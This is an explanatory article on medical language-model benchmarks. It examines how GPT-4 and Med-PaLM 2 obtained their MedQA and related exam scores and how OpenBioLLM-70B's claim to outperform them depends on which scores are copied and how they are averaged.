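# Medical AI exam scores: comparisons with GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, and what they show about clinical competence

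## The tests and the two reference models

Medical language models are programs that answer questions about symptoms, diseases and treatments after being trained on very large amounts of text. Developers often introduce a new one by claiming that it "outperforms GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2". GPT-4 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and Med-PaLM 2 is a medical model from Google. Both date from 2023. "Outperforms" usually means that the new model has higher multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which a model selects the option marked correct.

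To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know where the questions came from, what a person would score on them, and how the two older models got the scores that newer ones now have to beat. The reader also needs to know how exam scores relate to clinical competence, because passing a licensing exam is only one part of becoming a doctor.

### The questions

Comparisons with GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 typically use nine tests: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and six subsets of a larger test called MMLU. Hugging Face's *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024), a public ranking of medical models, uses the same nine.

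MedQA imitates the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). For *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues scraped 12,723 English questions, some real and some mock, from websites where students prepare for that exam. They kept a random tenth, 1,273, for testing. Almost all the questions are vignettes, short written patient cases edited down to what one question requires. They average about 117 words. In a much shorter, invented example, a 24-year-old woman has burning urination, then fever and flank pain, and her urine contains white-cell casts. Is this most likely (A) cystitis, (B) pyelonephritis, (C) a kidney stone or (D) a strained muscle? The answer key, the option recorded as correct, would be B.

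In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) count MedQA among the unofficial sources that approximate the USMLE, and they bought official practice material for a separate test of GPT-4. Hugging Face overstates the connection by describing MedQA as questions from the USMLE. The content is mostly textbook medicine. Two doctors checked 100 of MedQA's US questions against 18 standard textbooks and found enough there to answer 88.

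The Indian questions in *MedMCQA* are shorter and more direct. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected about 193,000 of them from mock tests and two entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG. They excluded questions that needed an image or a table and those containing the word "India". Candidates for these exams already hold a medical degree. A typical question is 13 words long and asks for one fact. Another invented example is "Which nerve supplies the diaphragm: the vagus, the phrenic, the accessory or the long thoracic?" The answer is the phrenic. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of open medical tests, dates the exam questions to between 1991 and 2022.

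MedMCQA's official test set has 6,150 questions, but its answers are secret, so developers have to submit their model's answers to a leaderboard to get a score. They usually report scores on the validation set instead, which has 4,183 questions from past NEET PG exams and is normally used to adjust a model before the final test. Pal and colleagues thought the test questions were harder, based on their vocabulary. The one comparison at hand suggests the opposite. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues scored 62.7% on the test set with their best method and 59.7% on 1,000 validation questions. Some later studies use only that sample of 1,000, so two "MedMCQA" scores may not cover the same questions.

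PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading comprehension using research articles whose titles are questions. The conclusion is removed from each abstract, and the reader answers yes, no or maybe from the rest. In an invented example, the question is "Does a nurse's phone call after discharge reduce readmission for heart failure?" The abstract reports that 18% of the patients who got a call were readmitted within a month, against 19% of the others (p = 0.8), so the answer is no. The test set has 500 such questions. Because the abstract comes with the question, a model needs much less stored medical knowledge than it does for MedQA. Some researchers remove the abstract so that a system has to search the literature. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), which describes one such system, marks this version with an asterisk. Scores on this version are not comparable with ordinary PubMedQA scores.

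MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to physics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it from questions that students had collected from free online sources (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). Medical comparisons use six subjects, with 1,089 four-option questions in total: clinical knowledge (265), medical genetics (100), anatomy (135), professional medicine (272), college biology (144) and college medicine (173). An invented example of an easy question is "Which chamber of the heart pumps blood into the aorta?" Professional medicine consists of USMLE-style practice questions. College biology covers undergraduate science, and a model can do well on it without knowing how to treat patients.

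Google's researchers had already combined all nine into a bundle called MultiMedQA, which Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) used to test Med-PaLM 2 in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. The bundle also includes LiveQA, MedicationQA and HealthSearchQA, three sets of health questions, mostly from consumers. These require written answers, which experts have to grade. Nori and colleagues did not use them to test GPT-4, and the Hugging Face ranking also omits them. A developer who cites "MultiMedQA" may therefore mean only the multiple-choice part.

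### What counts as a good score

| Test | Questions usually scored | Options | Score without any knowledge | Quoted pass mark | Quoted "expert" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4 | 25% | 60% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3 | 55% | none | 78% |
| Six MMLU subsets | 1,089 | 4 | 25% | 60% (professional medicine) | 87% (professional medicine) |

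Blind guessing among four options scores 25% on average. PubMedQA has three options, but always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, more than the one-third expected from guessing, because "yes" is the most common correct answer.

Nori and colleagues report that candidates need to answer roughly 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly to pass the real USMLE, and that the threshold varies from year to year. This pass mark applies only loosely to MedQA, partly because MedQA's questions are unofficial and partly because they have four options instead of five. MedQA's compilers deleted one wrong option from each question to stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the rest can expect to score 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 60% with five options, which is a bare pass, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 62.5% with four.

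PubMedQA is not an exam and has no pass mark, though Liévin and colleagues call the human score of 78% its "passing score". On the exams, the pass mark no longer separates one model from another. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* tested fourteen models on MedQA, some of them small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. All fourteen passed, with scores from 67.5% to 94.7%.

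Chance also affects comparisons between two models. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the accuracy measured over N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). At 86% accuracy, that is about one percentage point on MedQA and about three and a half points on the 100 medical genetics questions, where a two-point lead means two more correct answers.

### Where the human figures come from

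Liévin and colleagues list 87%, 90% and 78% as human "expert" scores, and Nananukul and Kejriwal still use them as the standard for 2026 models. None of these scores comes from giving the relevant test to a group of practising doctors.

The 87% figure was first used as an expert level for MMLU's professional medicine questions. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that USMLE candidates at the 95th percentile score around 87%, so the figure describes a very good student on the real exam. Later papers applied it to MedQA. The MedQA paper had deliberately given no human score, on the grounds that the best students get almost everything right while weak ones fail.

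Liévin and colleagues ran Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, on both sets and got about 70% on professional medicine and about 56% on MedQA. If people find MedQA harder to the same degree, a 95th-percentile student would score well below 87% on it. However, MedQA questions with one wrong option deleted are easier, which would raise the student's score. Finding out which effect is larger would require giving MedQA to a proper sample of doctors.

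The 90% figure for MedMCQA has even weaker support. Pal and colleagues state that "merit candidates" average 90% marks in these exams, but give no source, year or number of candidates. It is also the only one of the three thresholds that the best scores in the September 2026 runs did not reach, with a top MedMCQA result of 83.8%. That shortfall is hard to interpret because nobody can check the 90%.

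PubMedQA's 78% human score was measured on one person. Two M.D. candidates labelled the abstracts, but only the first could see each abstract's conclusion. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any item they still could not agree on. The second annotator's answers matched the final labels 78.0% of the time. The fourteen models of 2026 all scored between 74.8% and 81.6%, so "above human expert level" on this test means a few points higher than one medical student.

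### GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2

GPT-4, unlike Med-PaLM 2, had no special medical training. Nori and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested it with plain prompts, the text that a user gives a model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt first gives some solved examples (five in a 5-shot prompt) to show the model the format and kind of answer wanted. The examples don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, but they can raise its score considerably. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, scored about 37.7% zero-shot on MMLU as a whole and 43.9% with five examples.

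Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data, and it changes the model's parameters. Google used it to turn PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, into Med-PaLM 2. Singhal and colleagues used 10,178 training questions from MedQA, 182,822 from MedMCQA and 64 examples from the three consumer sets. They weighted the 64 examples to make up a quarter of the training mixture. Med-PaLM 2 was therefore trained on thousands of questions from the same websites as the MedQA test, in the same format. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can say what that model was trained on.

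Both models came out in the first half of 2023 and scored about 86% on MedQA, when the previous best was around 67%. Both teams also reported results on all nine tests, so later developers could copy a full set of scores for each model. Beating both models also sounds like beating the best general model and the best medical one, which was more or less true in 2023. By April 2024, Hugging Face was comparing small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with "GPT-4-base and Med-PaLM-2", which it presented as the strong commercial models.

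GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 are hard to retest because both are proprietary, and outsiders can reach them only through their owners. The highest GPT-4 scores belong to GPT-4-base, a version from before the training that made the model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. OpenAI did not release that version to the public, and it removed GPT-4 itself from ChatGPT in April 2025. Google offered Med-PaLM 2 to selected cloud customers but never to the general public. A developer who claims in 2026 that a new model outperforms either one has therefore probably compared a new result with a score from a 2023 paper.

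### What a licensing exam certifies

The USMLE has three steps. Students usually take Step 1 after their preclinical courses, and it covers basic science and the mechanisms of disease. Step 2, at the end of medical school, covers diagnosing and managing patients. Doctors take Step 3 during residency, the period of supervised hospital work after the degree, and they need it for a licence to practise unsupervised. Step 3 also includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case as it develops. MedQA has no such simulations, and it combines questions from different steps into one score.

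The exam is one of several checks on a human candidate. Licensing boards also require a medical degree and time in residency, where senior doctors watch the candidate take histories, examine patients and decide what to do when a patient's account does not make sense. The written paper can test mainly knowledge because other people check the rest. India's entrance exams certify less, since they select among people who have already qualified.

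A model that takes MedQA has been through none of this, so any inference about its clinical competence rests on its score alone. Whether the score supports that inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability that people use it to measure. Singhal and colleagues, who developed Med-PaLM 2, write that multiple-choice tests are a useful measure of a model's knowledge but do not capture its ability to give factual, safe answers to questions that need nuance. They therefore also had physicians compare the model's written answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers written by other physicians.

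## How GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 obtained their scores

Both models have several published MedQA scores. On the same 1,273 four-option questions, Med-PaLM 2's scores range from 79.7% to 86.5% and GPT-4's from 78.9% to 90.6%. The researchers varied the prompt, how many times they asked each question, and the model version. Anyone who reads that a new model has beaten GPT-4 or Med-PaLM 2 therefore needs to know which score it beat.

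### Med-PaLM 2: training, then three ways of asking

Singhal and colleagues first fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on a mixture of datasets. They gave MedQA and MedMCQA equal weight, 37.5% each, although MedMCQA had far more questions, so each MedQA question counted about 18 times as much as each MedMCQA question. The mixture included no PubMedQA questions. The researchers call this model "unified" because it had to handle both exam questions and consumers' questions that need written answers. They also trained a variant on multiple-choice questions alone.

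They then tried several ways of putting exam questions to the finished model. The simplest, a 5-shot prompt, gave 79.7% on MedQA.

The next method was chain-of-thought prompting, in which each solved example also contains the reasoning that leads to its answer. The model imitates the examples by writing out its own reasoning before it picks an option. This can help because a language model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so the written steps affect the final choice. One of Google's examples describes a man with a sore throat, a cough and a runny nose. The explanation rules out Epstein-Barr virus because his lymph nodes are not swollen, rules out *Mycoplasma* because his lungs are clear, and settles on a rhinovirus.

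Self-consistency means running the same prompt several times and taking the most common answer. The model's words are sampled partly at random, so the explanations differ and sometimes the answers do too. Singhal and colleagues generated 11 explanations for each question. Combining self-consistency with chain-of-thought gave 83.7%.

The invented patient from the previous section has burning urination, fever, flank pain and white-cell casts in her urine, and the correct answer is B, pyelonephritis. If the model answers once, and its explanation focuses on the burning urination and ends in A, cystitis, the question counts as wrong. If the researchers instead draw 11 explanations, and six end in B, four in A and one in C, the vote gives B and the question counts as correct. The score doesn't show that five of the 11 explanations ended in a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who asks the model once gets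 only one explanation, which could easily be one of those five.

Voting helps only on questions where the model tends to choose the right answer. In a simplified case, the samples are independent and all the wrong ones agree on one option. The majority of 11 samples is then right about 75% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 25% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore raises accuracy on a test that has more questions of the 60% kind than of the 40% kind.

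Google's own addition was ensemble refinement, which has two stages. The model first writes 11 explanations, as before. The researchers then paste all 11 into a new prompt along with the question, and the model writes a fresh explanation and answer. They run this second stage 33 times and take the most common answer. That makes 44 calls to the model per question, or about 56,000 for all of MedQA.

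In the second prompt, the researchers describe the 11 explanations as "student reasonings" and warn that some may be wrong. In their example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, and the question asks how the drug responsible produces its *beneficial* effect. Ten of the 11 explanations point to DNA damage, and eight of those name DNA cross-linking, one of the options. The other attributes the hearing damage to free radicals, which are also among the options, but the question doesn't ask about that side effect.

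A simple vote would have been enough in that case, but ensemble refinement could do better where the majority is wrong. If the samples for the woman with flank pain had split six to five in favour of cystitis, a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. In the second stage, though, the model might use a minority explanation that white-cell casts form in the kidney, and answer B. With ensemble refinement, Med-PaLM 2 scored 85.4% on MedQA.

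The rise from 79.7% to 85.4%, about 73 questions, came entirely from changes in how the researchers prompted the same model. The best-known figure, 86.5%, is from a different model, a variant that Google fine-tuned only on MedQA. The last 1.1 points, about 14 questions, came with that change of model.

| Med-PaLM 2 accuracy (%) | 5-shot | Chain-of-thought and vote | Ensemble refinement | Best reported |
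|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| MedMCQA | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| PubMedQA | 79.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Medical genetics | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Anatomy | 77.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 95.2 |
| College biology | 94.4 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| College medicine | 80.9 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

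The more elaborate methods did not always help. On PubMedQA, chain-of-thought and voting lowered the score by five points. The researchers then used separate development questions to find a better prompt for that test. The new prompt dropped the written reasoning, gave three randomly chosen examples for each question, and explained when "maybe" is the right answer. It scored 79.8% with one answer per question and 81.8% with a vote of 11. On professional medicine, accuracy fell with each more elaborate method, so plain 5-shot prompting scored highest.

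The "best reported" column therefore mixes four procedures: a specially trained variant for MedQA, a custom prompt for PubMedQA, a plain prompt for professional medicine and ensemble refinement for the other six tests. Taking the highest of several results also favours lucky ones when the test is small, as in professional medicine, where the gap between 92.3% and 95.2% is only eight questions.

### GPT-4 with a plain prompt

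Nori and colleagues wanted to know how well GPT-4 would do without skilled prompting. They gave it a one-line instruction, the question and the options, followed by the word "Answer" and an opening bracket. GPT-4 then produced one token, in this case a single letter. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step.

The researchers also made sure that the token would be one of the option letters. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a numerical score, and the researchers added 25 to the scores of A, B, C and D. The scores are logarithmic, so this multiplied each letter's odds against any token outside those four by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The four letters kept their ranking because each got the same increase. This meant GPT-4 could not reason in writing, ask for another test result or decline to answer.

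On MedQA questions with four options, GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot and 81.4% with five examples. The researchers drew those examples at random from the rest of the test set, with their answers. When they instead used examples that clinicians had chosen for Google's first Med-PaLM, the MedQA score rose to 82.3% but the MedMCQA score fell by a point, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered little. On MedQA's original five-option questions, the 5-shot score was 78.6%.

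On two sets of official USMLE practice material, GPT-4 averaged about 86.7% with five examples in the prompt (5-shot) and about 84% with none (zero-shot). Nori and colleagues call the 86.7% a zero-shot result in their introduction, but their detailed results list it as 5-shot.

The team also had access to GPT-4-base, the unreleased version from before the safety training. It scored 86.1% on MedQA with a plain prompt containing five examples, while the released model scored 81.4% with the same kind of prompt. Nori and colleagues suggest that the later training reduced accuracy on some medical tests, though the released model did slightly better on professional medicine. A claim that "GPT-4 scored 86% on MedQA" therefore describes a model that the public could not use.

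Which of the two 2023 models did better on MedQA depends on which figures are compared. With five examples each, GPT-4 scored 81.4% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%. In the highest figures from the original papers, Med-PaLM 2 leads by 86.5% to 86.1%, a difference of five questions. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 work, adds nearly identical 95% confidence intervals of 84.5 to 88.3 for Med-PaLM 2 and 84.1 to 88.0 for GPT-4-base. It also describes comparisons with GPT-4 as "not straightforward", because Google could not check GPT-4's training data for the test questions.

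Both versions of Google's paper also mislabel six of the 18 scores they list for GPT-4 and GPT-4-base across the nine tests. The six are labelled 5-shot but are zero-shot, and each is higher than the corresponding 5-shot score. On PubMedQA, for example, the 80.4% listed for GPT-4-base is its zero-shot score, and its 5-shot score was 77.4%. The error favours GPT-4, but its effect is small compared with that of ensemble refinement. A developer who copies the column will still report some zero-shot scores as 5-shot.

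### Medprompt

In November 2023, eight months after the first GPT-4 results, the Microsoft group tried to get as much accuracy as possible from the model without fine-tuning. Their method, Medprompt, raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2% (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*).

In Medprompt's preparation stage, GPT-4 works through the training questions, writing out its reasoning and an answer for each. The researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly, storing each with its reasoning and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. This filter removes reasoning that leads to a wrong option, but it can let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

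The system also computes an embedding for each test question and finds the five stored questions with the most similar embeddings, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A question about a kidney infection would probably bring up other questions about the urinary tract. The five questions go into the prompt as solved examples, along with GPT-4's own reasoning. GPT-4 then works through the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer is used as the final answer. Shuffling the options reduces the effect of any tendency to choose a particular position. With 20 examples and 11 attempts per question, the score rose to 90.6%.

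Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, lists the MedQA score at each stage:

| Prompt | MedQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 |
| Random solved examples | 83.9 |
| The same, with reasoning written by GPT-4 | 87.3 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4 |
| Five votes with shuffled options | 90.2 |

The first two figures are higher than the 78.9% and 81.4% that GPT-4 had scored in March with the same kinds of prompt, probably because the model had changed. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) state in *From Medprompt to o1* that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. If that explains the gap, about two and a half of the nearly nine points between 81.4% and 90.2% came from the newer model and the rest from prompting.

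The largest single gain came from the written reasoning. In a separate comparison with five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the explanations Google's team wrote for Med-PaLM 2 and 86.9% with its own. Nori and colleagues point out that GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed. Some of the human explanations were also poor. In one example, a bereaved woman has begun to check her door lock and count sheets of toilet paper, and the question is which neurotransmitter a drug should target. The explanation given for choosing serotonin is that it improves mood and affects digestion, with no mention of her checking or counting.

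| GPT-4 accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | 5-shot | GPT-4-base, 5-shot | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.9 | 81.4 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| MedMCQA | 69.5 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 86.0 | 86.4 | 88.7 | 95.8 |
| Medical genetics | 91.0 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| Anatomy | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Professional medicine | 93.0 | 93.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
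| College biology | 95.1 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| College medicine | 76.9 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 89.0 |

GPT-4 with Medprompt matched or beat Med-PaLM 2's best score on all nine tests. It used the same procedure on every test and made five model calls per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2. The researchers set aside a random fifth of each test while designing the method. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the researchers had probably not tailored the prompt to the questions they had seen.

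Despite its name, Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's accuracy over zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.1 points on the medical tests and 7.3 points on eight other sets of exam questions, in subjects including law, accounting and nursing. Most of the medical gain therefore seems to come from a better way of getting exam answers out of GPT-4, rather than from extra clinical skill.

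The recipe doesn't work for every model, either. *Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, reports a test of the recipe's parts on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model. Solved examples lowered the score, and just asking the model to reason step by step gave the best result, 64.0%. OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason before answering. Nori and colleagues found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA zero-shot and that it also did worse with five examples.

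Extra accuracy also costs money. In the same study, GPT-4o (a later member of the GPT-4 family) scored 88% on MedQA when given a few solved examples, and running the whole test cost roughly $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt scored 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with a vote of five scored 96% for about $500. A hospital can't tell from an accuracy figure alone which of these setups it would be paying for.

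### What physicians made of Med-PaLM 2's written answers

For the comparison on 1,066 consumer questions, Singhal and colleagues showed physicians pairs of answers without revealing which came from Med-PaLM 2 and which from another physician. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the US, the UK and India. For each pair, they chose the better answer or declared a tie on each of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, reasoning and likelihood of harm.

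Med-PaLM 2 did better on eight of the nine criteria. Raters judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of pairs, and the physician's did in 11.8%. They thought the physician's answer was more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of pairs and the model's in 6.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The model did worse on inaccurate or irrelevant content, which raters found more of in its answer in 26.6% of pairs and in the physician's in 14.1%.

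Length may explain part of this. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794 characters and the median physician answer about 338. A longer answer has room for more facts, both relevant and irrelevant, which fits the ratings. The physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and could look things up, but they had no particular patient in mind and knew only that they were writing for a layperson of average reading ability.

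When physicians rated answers to the 140 questions one at a time, the model's advantage disappeared. They rated 95.5% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 97.1% of the physician-written answers as having a low likelihood of harm, and there was no statistically significant difference on any of the 12 criteria. The set was too small to detect modest differences. Still, the two results together suggest that many of the physician-written answers were acceptable but seemed less thorough next to a fuller one.

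The team also wrote 240 adversarial questions to draw out harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, alcohol, medical misinformation and racial disparities in care. Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as having a low likelihood of harm, up from 79.4% for the first Med-PaLM. The comparison included no physicians' answers, so it cannot show whether a doctor would have done better.

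All these ratings are for the unified model, which scored 85.4% on MedQA. The 86.5% score came from the variant that Google had not prepared for consumer questions. Crediting "Med-PaLM 2" with both the record exam score and the physicians' preference therefore combines the results of two models. The unified model also wrote its answers in a single pass, without the 44 calls used for its exam score.

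The journal version adds a small pilot with 20 questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while caring for patients. For each question, Med-PaLM 2 drafted an answer, split it into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on them and wrote a new answer from what it found. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, while generalists had no clear preference between the two. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 questions. Still, the model compared less favourably in the pilot than on the consumer questions, where nobody compared it with specialists in the relevant field.

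### The developers' own warnings

Google Research's public *Med-PaLM* page describes Med-PaLM 2 as the first model to reach "human expert level" on USMLE-style questions. Singhal and colleagues are more careful in the research papers, where they caution that their rating scheme has not been formally validated, that longer answers may have earned better ratings, and that their adversarial questions do not fully assess safety, bias and equity.

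In March 2023, Nori and colleagues wrote of a "large gap" between doing well on exams and using GPT-4 successfully in clinics. They noted that small changes in wording can alter a model's output, and that experts must check any medical information it generates. They repeated the warning in November, when GPT-4 had just passed 90%. They added that better prompting may reduce the number of false statements but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

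Google's researchers also noted that neither their exam questions nor their ratings could measure whether Med-PaLM 2 would ask a follow-up question when one was needed, because every test consisted of one question and one final answer. For example, when someone asks whether a set of symptoms is worrying, the right response may be to ask about that person's medical history.

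## How a claim to outperform them is put together

Saama, a company that sells AI software for clinical trials, released the open-weight medical model OpenBioLLM-70B in 2024. Its developers announced it on Hugging Face that May with the words "Outperforms industry giants like GPT-4", and listed Med-PaLM 2 as another of the models it outperformed. Saama repeated the claim on its website in *Introducing OpenBioLLM-Llama3-70B & 8B*.

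The evidence is one table on the model's card, the page where a developer describes a model to people who might download it. These are the three rows that matter from the card on Hugging Face, turned on their side, with the number of questions added:

| Test | Questions | OpenBioLLM-70B, zero-shot | Med-PaLM 2, 5-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 78.16 | 79.7 | 78.87 |
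| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 74.01 | 71.3 | 69.52 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 78.97 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 92.93 | 88.3 | 86.04 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 93.20 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 83.90 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 93.75 | 95.2 | 93.01 |
| College biology | 144 | 93.83 | 94.4 | 95.14 |
| College medicine | 173 | 85.75 | 80.9 | 76.88 |
| **Mean of the nine** | | **86.06** | **84.08** | **82.85** |

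The claim is based on OpenBioLLM-70B's average score across nine tests, which is 2.0 points higher than Med-PaLM 2's and 3.2 higher than GPT-4's. On MedQA, the test most like a licensing exam, it scored lowest of the three, with 995 correct answers, nine fewer than GPT-4 and about 20 fewer than Med-PaLM 2. It also scored below Med-PaLM 2 on PubMedQA, professional medicine and college biology, so it has the highest score on five of the nine tests.

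### Nine scores, one average

The mean weights all nine tests equally, regardless of size. The six MMLU subsets have 1,089 questions in total, fewer than MedQA alone, but they make up two thirds of the mean. One genetics question counts as much as 13 MedQA questions or 42 MedMCQA questions.

Nearly all of the lead over Med-PaLM 2 comes from the six small MMLU subsets. The differences on the nine tests add up to 17.7 points, an average lead of 2.0. The MMLU subsets contribute 16.8 points and MedMCQA contributes 2.7, while MedQA and PubMedQA together lower the total by 1.8. A third of the lead comes from anatomy, where the gap is about eight questions.

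An alternative is to pool the questions and count each one once. On the 2,862 questions outside MedMCQA, OpenBioLLM-70B scores 83.2% and Med-PaLM 2 scores 83.0%, a difference of about seven questions. Adding MedMCQA's 4,183 questions widens OpenBioLLM-70B's lead to 1.7 points.

Pooling also distorts the result, because MedMCQA then carries 59% of the weight. Some developers combine only some of the tests. *BioMistral* (2024), which describes another open medical model, merges the six MMLU subsets into a single test. If MMLU counts as one test of four, the lead over Med-PaLM 2 is 0.9 points.

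| Way of averaging | Lead over Med-PaLM 2 (points) | Lead over GPT-4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, equal weight (the card) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Four tests, equal weight | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| All 7,045 questions, equal weight | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| The 2,862 questions outside MedMCQA | 0.2 | 1.8 |

OpenBioLLM-70B stays ahead in every row, and its lead over GPT-4 holds up fairly well. Its lead over Med-PaLM 2 depends a lot on the weighting. Nobody has a good argument for giving 100 genetics questions as much weight as 1,273 patient vignettes, which is what a simple average of the test scores does.

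### Which GPT-4, which Med-PaLM 2

Saama copied both rivals' scores from the 2023 papers rather than running the models itself, and it says so in a note on the card. In the same note, Saama explains that the prompting is mixed because it used 5-shot scores for Med-PaLM 2, as Google published no zero-shot ones.

That mismatch is a small matter. If anything it helps Med-PaLM 2, because solved examples often raise a score. GPT-4 would have gained about half a point from its own 5-shot results. Far more depends on which of the published rows a developer decides to copy. Here are the nine-test means for all the main candidates, worked out from the scores that Singhal and colleagues and Nori and colleagues reported in 2023:

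| Model and method | Nine-test mean (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot (on the card) | 82.9 |
| GPT-4, 5-shot | 83.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2, chain-of-thought and vote | 84.1 |
| Med-PaLM 2, 5-shot (on the card) | 84.1 |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-base, zero-shot | 86.0 |
| **OpenBioLLM-70B, zero-shot** | **86.1** |
| GPT-4-base, 5-shot | 86.3 |
| Med-PaLM 2, best result on each test | 86.7 |
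| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 90.8 |

Using Med-PaLM 2's best published results reverses the order. Its mean is then 86.66, which is 0.6 points higher than OpenBioLLM-70B's. GPT-4-base with five examples also scores slightly higher than OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-4 with Medprompt scores almost five points higher. Microsoft had published the Medprompt scores six months before Saama's announcement.

Saama can reasonably argue that the plain-prompt rows are the closest match, because OpenBioLLM-70B answered each question once, without examples. The row of best results favours Med-PaLM 2 because it uses the highest-scoring method for each test, which Nori and colleagues call "choose best", and most of those results took 44 calls per question. With ensemble refinement on every test, Med-PaLM 2 again scores below OpenBioLLM-70B.

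The defence supports a narrower claim, that OpenBioLLM-70B has a higher average than GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 when all three get simple prompts. "Outperforms GPT-4" sounds like a claim about GPT-4's best performance, which was already 90.8% on these tests.

Other developers used different scores for Med-PaLM 2. *BioMedLM* (2024), which describes a much smaller medical model, lists Med-PaLM 2 at 85.4% on MedQA and labels the method "few-shot", but in Google's paper 85.4% is the ensemble refinement score. Saama's figure for the same model and test is 79.7%, which also comes from Google's paper. A new model that scored 82% on MedQA would therefore beat Med-PaLM 2 in Saama's table but not in the *BioMedLM* table.

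### How much of the lead could be chance

A different set of questions of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. For OpenBioLLM-70B on MedQA, the standard error formula from the first section gives √(0.782 × 0.218/1,273), or 1.2 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.3 points either way. The margin is about 5 points on the 100 genetics questions and about 6 on the 135 anatomy questions.

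The difference between two models' scores has a wider margin of error than either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. This margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. On MedQA it is 3.2 points, so OpenBioLLM-70B's 1.5-point deficit against Med-PaLM 2 could easily be due to chance.

Eight of the nine differences between these two models, including the six-point lead in anatomy, are also within the margin of error. The exception is MedMCQA, where OpenBioLLM-70B leads by 2.7 points and the margin is 1.9 points because the test has 4,183 questions.

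On the nine-test mean, the lead over Med-PaLM 2 is 2.0 points and the margin of error on the difference is about 2.0, so that result is borderline. The 3.2-point lead over GPT-4's zero-shot result is clearly outside the margin of error.

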